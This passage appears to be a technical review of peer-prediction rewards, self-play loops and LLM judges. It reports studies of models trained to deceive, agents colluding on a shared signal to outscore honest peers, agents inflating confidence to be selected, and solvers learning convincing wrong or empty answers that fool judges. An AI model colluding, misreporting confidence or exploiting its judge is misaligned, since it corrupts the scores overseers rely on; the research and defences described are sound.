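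where $I_0$ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, $L_0$ limits how far beliefs differ, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. Take $I_0 + L_0 = 1$, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Yes/no questions then need about 630 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,024 characters, which the paper gives as one possible answer space, the formula requires around 800,000 of each. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem offers no guarantee for the four participants and one expert in the training experiment.

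"Honest" in both theorems means an agent reports its own answer. If all the participants share a misconception, reporting it is honest and earns as much as reporting shared knowledge would.

### An example with two agents

Suppose two agents each privately arrive at a yes or a no. Each answer is equally likely, the two agree 80% of the time, and the expert knows this. Without the source's answer, the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 50%. With it, the probability is 80% if the two agree and 20% if they do not. Honest agents therefore earn, on average,

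$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19 \text{ nats}.$$

Other strategies earn more or less than this, partly depending on what the expert has worked out:

| What the agents report | What the expert believes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | Both are honest | 0.19 |
| One inverts its answer, the other is honest | Both are honest | −0.64 |
| One always says yes, the other is honest | One always says yes | 0 |
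| Both invert their answers | Both invert | 0.19 |
| Both report the same coin flip | Their answers always match | 0.69 |

The theorem rules out doing better than honesty by lying alone, which scores 0.83 nats lower, or by giving empty answers. But it allows two agents that both swap yes and no to score exactly the same as honest agents, because an expert that knows the code learns just as much from their answers. In practice, to reach this tie, agents that start out honest and change one at a time would have to go through the lower-scoring stage where only one of them lies.

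The coin flip is a more serious problem because it gives agents over three times the reward of honest reporting. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only agents that base their reports on their own private answers. Here the agents ignore those answers and report something else they both know.

Any habit that language models share can serve the same purpose as a coin they agree on, if the expert cannot predict the habit's effect from the question alone. Copies of one model share many habits, and a small expert will miss more of them than a large one.

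### Repairing a model trained to deceive

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, with a 50-50 split for cross-validation, and required free-form answers. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. For each question, the researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

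They first damaged a Llama-3.1-8B model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 of the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Answer keys served only to measure accuracy, which was 50.8% before any of this training:

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | After 6,400 steps on the pairs | Share of the loss recovered |
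|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The paper describes this as recovering most of the drop, which is a slight overstatement, but the recovery is impressive for a reward from a model with 135 million parameters. Pairs chosen by an ordinary language-model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

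However, the experiment was an easy test of the score, because three of the four participants were honest copies of the model from before it was damaged. If the score usually ranked the one liar last, the damaged model learned to write more like those copies and less like the liar. This shows that the score can identify a lone liar, but not that it can make a model better than the participants that supply the answers. Qiu and colleagues report that the same training had little effect on an undamaged model.

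They also take the result as a sign that peer prediction is "robust against optimization pressure". But the pairs were fixed before training, so the model could not try out answers and discover which ones the expert overrated. A real test would score the model's own answers throughout training, which is also the setting the theorems are about.

### Why a weaker expert can do better

A separate experiment tested how well the scores identify lying participants. The participants were honest and deceptive versions of the same model, which was Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma2-27B. The experts ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still worked well when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

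Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A witness makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out most of the answer alone, but a weak juror has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of damage. The explanation is plausible, and the trend also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. However, the trend does not always hold. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered the same questions, the honest one scored higher 81% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B as the expert, even though the expert was larger than the participants.

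Detecting lies is also easier than detecting errors. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The best expert, with 0.5 billion parameters, came close to the best judge despite being much smaller, but the theory doesn't predict that this size would be the right choice. The researchers point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong label are always low. When they averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the correlation across subjects was 0.50. It reached 0.80 within mathematics but was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in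 general knowledge.

They recommend choosing the expert by testing several models on a small set of questions with known answers. This is good advice, but it means the method still needs a small answer key. The test should also measure correctness in the relevant subject, since an expert that is good at spotting liars may still prefer wrong answers.

### How far it depends on an honest majority

With a Mistral-7B expert and four Llama-3.1-8B participants, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but deception scored better when two or three were deceptive. With a SmolLM-360M expert, honest participants still scored better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. By this comparison,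 honesty scored better overall in every mix with the SmolLM expert. They present these as first results and list collusion among the limits of their theorems.

They also tested whether the score simply rewards resembling the majority, using three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families. Small experts again did better than large ones. This is good evidence that a weak expert can sometimes recognise honesty without a majority to guide it, but the theory does not explain how. By Bayes' rule, the score equals

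$$\log \frac{\Pr(A_s, A_t)}{\Pr(A_s)\Pr(A_t)},$$

which stays the same if source and target swap places. So with only two participants, a perfectly consistent expert would always give both the same score. In the example above, when one agent inverts its answers without the expert noticing, its honest partner loses 0.64 as well.

In practice, experts do give two participants different scores. With SmolLM-360M as the expert and two copies of Qwen2.5-3B as participants, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert and two copies of Qwen2.5-7B as participants, the honest copy scored higher on only 44%. Part of the difference between participants' scores may arise because the algorithm also scores each answer on how well it predicts itself, a term that the proof leaves out. The rest must come from inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities. These happen to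 favour honest text in most of the pairings tested, but that could change when participants train against them.

A consistent expert rewards participants for how closely their answers are linked to the rest of the group's. Colluders can then outscore even a clear honest majority. Suppose six agents answer yes/no questions. Four are honest, and any two of them agree 80% of the time, so each earns about 0.19 from each of the other three, for a total of 0.58. The remaining two report a shared coin flip and earn 0.69 from each other. Neither group's answers help predict the other's, so the two colluders get the highest scores.

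### Making collusion pay less

Miller and colleagues already proposed several defences. After all the reports are in, the program can choose at random whose report each rater has to predict. It can bring in an outside expert when the pattern of ratings looks suspicious. It can also charge each rater for another rater's payment, so that the group never gains.

The Bayesian Truth Serum already has this last property, because the scores in a group always add up to zero. If everyone reports a shared coin flip and forecasts that everyone will, both parts of the score are zero, and the 0.69 disappears. Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that a group cannot raise the first part of its score above the honest level by agreeing in advance on one answering rule for everyone. However, once a group has settled on the coin flip, all its scores are equal, so training would not push it back towards honesty.

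*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) corrects for the shared signal directly. Crowd workers who paste in answers from a chatbot can agree with each other without doing the work, so the method generates labels with a language model and rewards workers only for agreement beyond what those labels explain. In the coin example, an expert that already knows the coin can predict the target's answer with certainty, so the source's answer adds nothing and earns 0. The method works only if the designer's labels capture what the agents share. The paper shows that its assumptions are necessary, and that when they fail, agents may gain by combining the low-effort signal with their real one.

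For language models, the natural first step is to use participants from different model families and to include several other models' answers in the information the expert starts with. Qiu and colleagues varied the families in some of their tests, but not in the training experiment.

### Later uses of the idea

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train a model against sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to believe. The model answers a true/false question many times while the user pushes a view, and each response includes a forecast of how many of the other responses will answer "true". The truth serum rewards dissenting answers when they are more common than the group forecast. On their benchmark, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The truth serum did about as well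 as training on correct answers, without needing labels.

Mytsyk and colleagues then compared four peer-prediction rewards. Honesty is an equilibrium under all four, but only the truth serum and a simpler scheme without forecasts reduced sycophancy. The other two, versions of the truth serum designed for small groups, did not, even though each group of responses is small. They suspect that the successful rewards worked because they give higher scores to rarer answers, but call this a conjecture because it rests on four rewards and one dataset. If they are right, the proof that honesty is an equilibrium was a poor guide to which reward would work, and a bonus for rare answers could do harm on questions where the rare answer is usually wrong.

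*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to try to correct answers that disagree with the group, rather than to reward honesty. Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answer a mathematics problem one after another, and the last answer serves as the group's. Each earlier model then trains on its own answer, with less weight the better that answer predicts the last one. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points. However, the published algorithm trains each model to repeat its own answer, so it most strongly reinforces the answers it is meant to correct. The gains may therefore have a different cause from the one the paper proposes.

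All of these guarantees also assume that agents care only about the score. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested what happens when they have another incentive. Agents reported their confidence in an answer, and a system selected the most confident ones. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, they raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, and 96% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a reward for accurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but 52% still crossed. Miller and colleagues handle such outside incentives by multiplying the reward for honesty until it outweighs them, which requires the designer to know how large they are.

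## Why co-evolving agents stall, cycle or lose variety

Learning agents can stop learning from one another even when every reward is accurate. Researchers who evolved competing computer programs saw this long before anyone tried co-evolution with language models. They found that agents can cycle through the same strategies, that one side can win so completely that the other has nothing to learn from, and that both sides can settle at a mediocre level.

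### Beating the last opponent without improving

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) traces one of the main difficulties to games in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A population in such a game may cycle through the same strategies even though every step looks like an improvement.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and train each new agent to beat the one before it:

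| Agent | Move | Score against the previous agent | Average score against all three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | 0 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | 0 |

Suppose each new agent learns to beat the previous one, but agent 4 ends up playing exactly as agent 1 did. An agent's score against its latest opponent doesn't show this cycle. Testing each agent against all earlier ones reveals it as soon as agent 3 loses to agent 1.

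Ordinary self-play assumes that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this assumption fails in cyclic games, and that cycles often arise in games such as poker and StarCraft. According to *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), a population in a strictly competitive game can keep cycling instead of settling on the best mixture of moves. The paper also notes that cycles can be useful because they keep several strategies in use.

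The usual remedy is to keep old opponents in training. If agent 4 has to play agents 1, 2 and 3, every move averages 0, so returning to rock gives no advantage. If the pool later contains two rocks, one paper and one scissors, paper averages 0.25 and the next agent will choose it, which brings the pool back towards balance. No opponent can gain an advantage over a balanced pool as a whole, although each member is still easy to beat. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) credits training against past opponents and populations with reducing cycles in game-playing systems. The drawback is that agents spend time practising against strategies that may no longer matter.

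### When one side always wins, or both settle

*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites Ficici and Pollack (1998) for two further dangers. One side may collapse, or both may settle into a stable state where neither produces anything new.

The collapse of one side is also called disengagement. An agent that loses every game, or gets every answer wrong, learns nothing because all its rewards are the same. An average score can hide this. A solver that gets half of its answers right over 100 tasks might solve each task half the time, which makes every task useful for training, or it might always solve 50 tasks and never solve the other 50, in which case none are useful. Measuring the share of tasks with mixed results distinguishes the two cases.

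*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) builds this check into its training loop, which keeps only problems that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails. It also draws 20% of the solver's training problems from earlier rounds, which applies the idea of past opponents to tasks.

Mediocre stability is harder to notice because training still produces a signal. The two foragers in the stag hunt are stuck this way, because neither gains by being the first to hunt. A proposer and a solver could get stuck on variations of one kind of question that the solver gets right about half the time. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example from Absolute Zero, whose proposer tended to write programs that returned their input unchanged.

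The solver's success rate on fresh questions hides this failure, since it can stay near 50% whether or not anything improves. Testing solvers on questions from other rounds reveals it. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested its own system this way, after training it from Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The test used 200 questions from each of five rounds, with GPT-4o's answers as the key. The solver scored between 47% and 51% on each round's fresh questions, even though the questions became harder and the solver improved. The untrained model scored 47.5% on the first round's questions and 39% on the fifth round's, while the final solver scored 60.5% and 50.5%.

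### How R-Zero repeats itself

R-Zero, whose proposer is rewarded most for questions that split the solver's answers evenly, stopped improving sooner. When Li and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% by the third round, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.2% before training to 54.7%, then fell only to 53.1%.

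The growing share of wrong labels in R-Zero probably explains part of this. Li and colleagues also blame a loss of variety. R-Zero's safeguard against repetition fails to detect that loss for two reasons.

A proposer's questions can look more varied than they are for two reasons. The first is called the local diversity illusion. R-Zero penalises a question only for resembling others in the same batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds without penalty. The second, the surface diversity illusion, comes from measuring similarity by shared wording. One question might ask how many chickens and rabbits a farmer has if the animals have 35 heads and 94 legs, and another might ask how many motorcycles and cars are in a car park if the 35 vehicles have 94 wheels. The wording differs, but both questions lead to the same two equations and the same answer, 23 and 12, so a solver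 that can do one learns little from the other.

During training, the repetition penalty fell while actual repetition rose. GPT-4o compared each new question with its three closest predecessors, and the share it classified as equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%. Some increase is expected because the pool of earlier questions grows every round, which makes a match more likely. But in R-Diverse the share fell from 59% to 53% despite the same growth, so the growing pool does not explain the difference between the systems. More than half of R-Diverse's questions still repeated earlier ones.

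R-Diverse stores all usable questions from earlier rounds and penalises new ones for resembling them. If $s_{\max}$ is a question's similarity to its closest match in the store and $s_{\text{mean}}$ its average similarity to the whole store, the penalty is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s_{\max} - 0.5]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s_{\text{mean}} - 0.25]_+,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative values into zero. A question with similarities of 0.9 and 0.35 loses 0.25, which is half of the most it can earn for difficulty. To look past the wording, a separate 7-billion-parameter coding model first turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and the system compares the programs. The farm and the car park would then look almost identical. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that it keeps practising earlier skills.

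With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% after five rounds and the larger one 56.5%. Removing the store and the old questions lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and comparing wording instead of programs lowered it by 2.1 points. The method requires tasks that a short program can capture, so it would be of little use for essays.

Five rounds were also too few to show that the problem was solved. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Diverse for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark peaked at 49.9% in round 8 and fell to 45.5% by the end. Chu and colleagues reported that J-Zero improved steadily for ten rounds, but it too could decline later.

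Three studies ran R-Zero from the same 4-billion-parameter model, but it peaked in round 2 for Chu and colleagues, round 3 for Li and colleagues and round 9 for Wang and colleagues. The rounds differed in length and settings, so a designer cannot copy a stopping point from a paper and has to monitor the run.

### Removing words at random

A proposer can still find forms of repetition that a penalty does not cover. Dineen and colleagues instead restrict what it can write. Before each batch, their method, vocabulary dropout, removes a new random 15% or 25% of the tokens from the proposer's vocabulary, except those needed for the answer format. If a frequently used template needs ten particular tokens and the method removes 25%, all ten are available in only $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, of batches. The proposer therefore has to keep finding other ways to write a question, which often leads to different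 questions. The method applies both while the proposer is training and when it writes questions for the solver.

Dineen and colleagues tested this in a version of R-Zero that rewards the solver for matching the proposer's answer instead of one chosen by vote. Without dropout, the proposer's questions narrowed mostly between the first and second rounds. The average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 50% to 86% with 4-billion-parameter models and from 71% to 92% with 8-billion-parameter models. Most questions had become so easy that R-Zero's filter would reject them. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct types of question, stopped growing just as early.

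Two other measures of variety stayed flat throughout: the overlap in wording between questions, and the share of questions whose meaning, as represented by a separate language model, was far from that of every earlier question. So measuring meaning instead of wording is not enough to reveal the problem. Agreement among the solver's answers is a better early warning, and R-Zero already computes it.

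These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, from three runs each:

| Setting | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| No dropout | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| 15% of tokens removed | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% of tokens removed | 36.5% | 43.8% |

More than four fifths of the 4.4-point gain in the last column, from 39.4% to 43.8%, comes from three competition tests, AMC and two years of AIME, where scores vary a lot. On AMC, the standard error without dropout was 7.7 points. Two existing methods that keep the proposer's choices from becoming too predictable also gained about 2 points at this size, although they barely changed measures such as question length. Some of the 4.4 points may therefore have little to do with more varied questions.

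A follow-up experiment gives better evidence for variety. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those that GPT-5-mini independently answered the same way, and used them to train a fresh 4-billion-parameter model. It averaged 41.3% over seven benchmarks when trained on the dropout questions and 38.2% when trained on the ordinary ones. The dropout questions themselves seem to have been better, since the filtering removed most of the wrong answers and the original solver was not used.

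The right amount of dropout depends on the models. Removing 25% of the tokens hurt the smaller pair, and dropout lowered performance by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver. Dropout also doesn't fix wrong answers. With or without it, only 32% to 39% of the proposer's answers were correct by the last round.

### Measuring whether a round adds anything new

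Variety is useful only if the solver can learn from it, and random text is as varied as text can be but has no patterns to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore use a measure called epiplexity. To compute it, they train a model on the data, add up its prediction errors during the first pass, and subtract the errors that the trained model still makes on the same data. The score is high only for text with patterns that the model can still learn. Random text scores close to zero because training doesn't reduce the errors, and so does text that the model has already mastered, because it makes few errors from the start.

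Liu and colleagues tracked epiplexity during self-play on coding tasks like those of Absolute Zero. It fluctuated widely instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems narrowed. They describe the experiment as a small diagnostic one and warn that not all the learnable patterns epiplexity measures are useful for the task. Vocabulary dropout raised epiplexity by about 35%, which agrees with the other evidence on that method.

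Wang and colleagues propose a simpler measure, learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text:

$$C_t = \bar\ell_{t-1}(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar\ell_{t-1}(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the text of round $t$, and $\bar\ell_{t-1}$ is the average error per token of the small model trained on round $t-1$. If that model fits its round perfectly, the gain equals

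$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1}),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution that the text of round $t$ comes from and $H$ is its entropy, or unpredictability.

Suppose questions differ only in whether they are algebra or geometry. Going from 90% algebra to an even split gives a gain of 0.88 nats, because geometry used to be rare. Going from an even split to 90% algebra gives 0, because the new round contains nothing unfamiliar. Narrowing further, from 90% to 99% algebra, gives −0.20 nats.

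Wang and colleagues predict that the gain shrinks towards zero in a closed loop, where nothing new enters from outside. Accuracy should rise while the gain is positive and level off as the gain nears zero. If training continues, the model only becomes more likely to produce what it already produces, and accuracy should fall.

They tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base with six methods for 15 rounds each. In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value between one and four rounds before accuracy on MATH peaked. The drop came one round before the peak with Llama-3.1-8B and with Qwen3-4B on programming problems. When a run switched from mathematics to programming, the drop came two rounds too late to serve as a warning unless the researchers retrained the small model on the new task.

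The most detailed results come from a loop with no special selection of questions. (One part of the paper calls this loop R-Zero, but the paper reports separate results for the two elsewhere.) Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the number of different correct solutions per problem fell by almost half. According to the paper's implementation notes, this loop checked answers against known correct answers, so wrong labels probably did not cause the decline.

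The gain works nearly as well as an answer key for deciding when to stop a run. Wang and colleagues stopped each run once the gain had stayed below the threshold for two rounds, which gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% at round 15. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improved gave 47.0%, and the best possible stopping points gave 47.2%. Monitoring accuracy is therefore the better choice when a modest set of correct answers is available, though it would not detect a loss of safe behaviour. The gain is most useful when no such answers exist.

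A gain near zero is a good reason to stop, but a high gain is weaker evidence that training is going well. Unlike epiplexity, it doesn't separate learnable patterns from noise, so a round of gibberish would score very high. It also compares each round only with the one before, so it can miss cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. A proposer that alternated between 90% algebra and 90% geometry would show a gain of 1.76 nats every round without asking anything new. This is a realistic worry, since Li and colleagues found that R-Zero recycles old questions. Training the small model on all earlier rounds would be a simple fix.

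Wang and colleagues also prove that a closed loop cannot add information about the target skill beyond what the starting model had. Self-training can still help, because a model can contain information that it cannot yet use, much as a person who knows the rules of multiplication still improves with practice. But this improvement eventually stops. When the gain had stayed low for two rounds, they added unfamiliar outside problems that resembled those the model got wrong. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 53.6% to 55.7%.

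## How agents learn to exploit the agents that judge them

A solver rewarded by a judge that makes mistakes can earn more by writing wrong answers that the judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured the extent of this exploitation when a language model trains on its own verdicts, and then tried to stop it.

### A loop with a hidden anchor

Zhou's main experiments used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then scored each answer between 0 and 1 without seeing the correct answer, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as accepted. For each question with both accepted and rejected answers, Zhou paired one of each and used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the accepted one. The loop ran for two rounds, with three random seeds.

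To find out what the model was learning, Zhou kept a hidden anchor, a set of known correct answers that a program compared with the model's final answers. The anchor never appeared in a prompt or affected training. Zhou also deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and requiring it to reply in a rigid data format, with an answer and a brief trace of its working. Under these conditions, the model got about a fifth of the problems right, although it can solve 93% of them when it works them out as a judge.

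On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%. Accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

### Where the gap comes from

The judge-truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let $a$ be the solver's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share $a(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - a)\,\text{FPR}$ of all answers. Subtracting $a$ gives

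$$\text{gap} = (1 - a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \;\le\; 1 - a.$$

The limit holds because FPR cannot exceed 1 and the second term can only reduce the gap. A solver that is right 90% of the time cannot have a gap above 10 points, however bad the judge is. For a solver that is right 21% of the time, the gap can reach 79 points.

Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of the right ones. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. After training, in the run where the judge's errors grew least, it accepted 90.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of the right ones, for a gap of about 0.72. The gap averaged 0.74 over the three runs.

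About two thirds of the final gap existed before training began. Self-play made the judge worse, but it was already bad enough that a check against the anchor on the first day would have ruled it out.

Agents also learn to exploit a judge more easily when their own accuracy is low. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that see a reference answer but sometimes accept an empty reply, such as a lone curly bracket. They planted 14 kinds of empty reply in the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and then trained it against seven judges. The model learned to exploit a judge in 12 of 36 runs, all of them on hard questions. On a hard question, the empty reply is often the only answer the judge accepts, which gives it more weight in the update. In a group of eight answers, a single accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5, whereas each of six accepted answers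 gets about 0.5.

For each kind of reply, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 runs, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product, while the kind with the highest acceptance rate came first in only 6. When the researchers did not plant such replies, they were very rare (19 in about 175,000), and the model never learned to exploit them. Ordinary wrong answers, by contrast, made up 79% of what Zhou's model wrote at the start, and the judge accepted most of them.

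### More convincing answers or a more lenient judge

In Zhou's loop, one network both answers and judges, so acceptance could rise because the answers changed or because the judging standard loosened. To tell which, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, that model accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. These later answers were also shorter on average and cleanly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

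As a control, Zhou ran the same loop but rewarded correct answers instead of using the judge's reward. The gap did not change, so the judge's reward caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only 3 points in the control. The model could hardly learn any mathematics in a loop this short, so flat accuracy under the judge is weak evidence that models learn nothing from judges.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a longer test with separate, frozen judges. The solvers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which wrote out full solutions to GSM8K problems. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and answered yes or no without reasoning. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The solver set the problem up correctly but wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 31 as the answer.

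Wang tested 12 pairings of solver and judge. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points. When rewarded for correct answers instead, the larger solver gained 5.4 points, so the judges had limited that model's improvement. The smaller solver gained little even with this reward.

Accuracy collapsed under some judges. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller solver's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept almost everything. Zhou uses the solver's starting accuracy as the ceiling on the gap, which works when accuracy stays flat, but a bad judge can lower accuracy and so allow a larger gap.

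### The defences that failed

Zhou gave the answers from before and after training to other judges, which had played no part in the loop. These are the results from the run where the judge's errors grew least:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Lead of right over wrong answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% | 31.3 points | 5.9 points |
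| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 36.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 37.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 20.7 | 5.1 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must agree | 43.8% | 55.2% | 31.1 | 8.6 |

The last two columns give the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which fell for every judge. Even the panel, which rejects an answer if any member objects, accepted over half the wrong answers after training.

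Training against better judges did not help either. When a Llama model judged the Qwen solver during training, the gap still reached 40 points. When the panel supplied the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou also told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

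Larger judges are somewhat harder to exploit. In Wang's experiments with the smaller solver, the Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers, compared with 86% for the 3-billion judge and 47% for the 7-billion judge. But size is a poor predictor of resistance to exploitation across model families, and so is accuracy on ordinary answers. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. On hard questions, the solver learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

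### Why judges fail together

According to Zhou, judges mostly assess how plausible an answer looks, and different judges find the same things plausible. Suppose half of a solver's wrong answers are polished and half are clumsy. Each of three judges accepts 90% of the polished ones and 10% of the clumsy ones, or 50% overall. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Instead, all three accept $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the polished ones and almost none of the clumsy ones, which is 36% of all wrong answers. If the solver learns to write only polished errors, all three judges accept 73% of them.

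Zhou proves this for any number of judges. With three, let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be their chances of accepting a wrong answer, which depend on how plausible the answer looks, and let a bar stand for the average over all wrong answers. If no judge ever becomes less likely to accept as plausibility rises, then

$$\overline{f_1 f_2 f_3} \ge \bar f_1 \, \bar f_2 \, \bar f_3.$$

The left side is how often the whole panel accepts a wrong answer, and the right side is how often it would do so if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. Majority voting and other ways of combining the verdicts have the same weakness, as long as an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer.

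The measured rates fit this fairly well. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers, compared with the 24% it would have accepted if the judges' mistakes had been unrelated. After training, it accepted 55%, compared with 47% for unrelated mistakes. By then each judge was accepting so many wrong answers that the panel would have been close to useless even if their mistakes had been unrelated.

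Judges also share errors when nobody has trained against them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on language inference benchmarks and found that the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another type of judge.

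The overlap is only partial, though. Wang showed Llama-3.2-3B the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled Llama, while those that had fooled the two larger ones sometimes did. A judge from another family is therefore still useful for detecting exploitation, but its approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct when a solver has learned to make that answer convincing.

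### A judge that answers first

The remedy that worked in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge write down its own answer before judging the solver's, and accept only if the two matched. The judge could still see the solver's answer, but it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou just told it to work out the problem. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the solver's answer. It then accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones, both before and after self-play.

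This works because of what a mistake now requires. If the solver answers 31 and the truth is 41, the judge accepts only if it also arrives at 31, and it cannot do that more often than it gets the problem wrong. As long as the judge reaches its answer independently of the solver's,

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{(judge's own accuracy)}.$$

With an accuracy of 93%, the ceiling is 7%. The judge that accepted 71.9% was far above it, so either it had not followed the instructions or the solver's answer had influenced its working, an effect Zhou calls anchoring.

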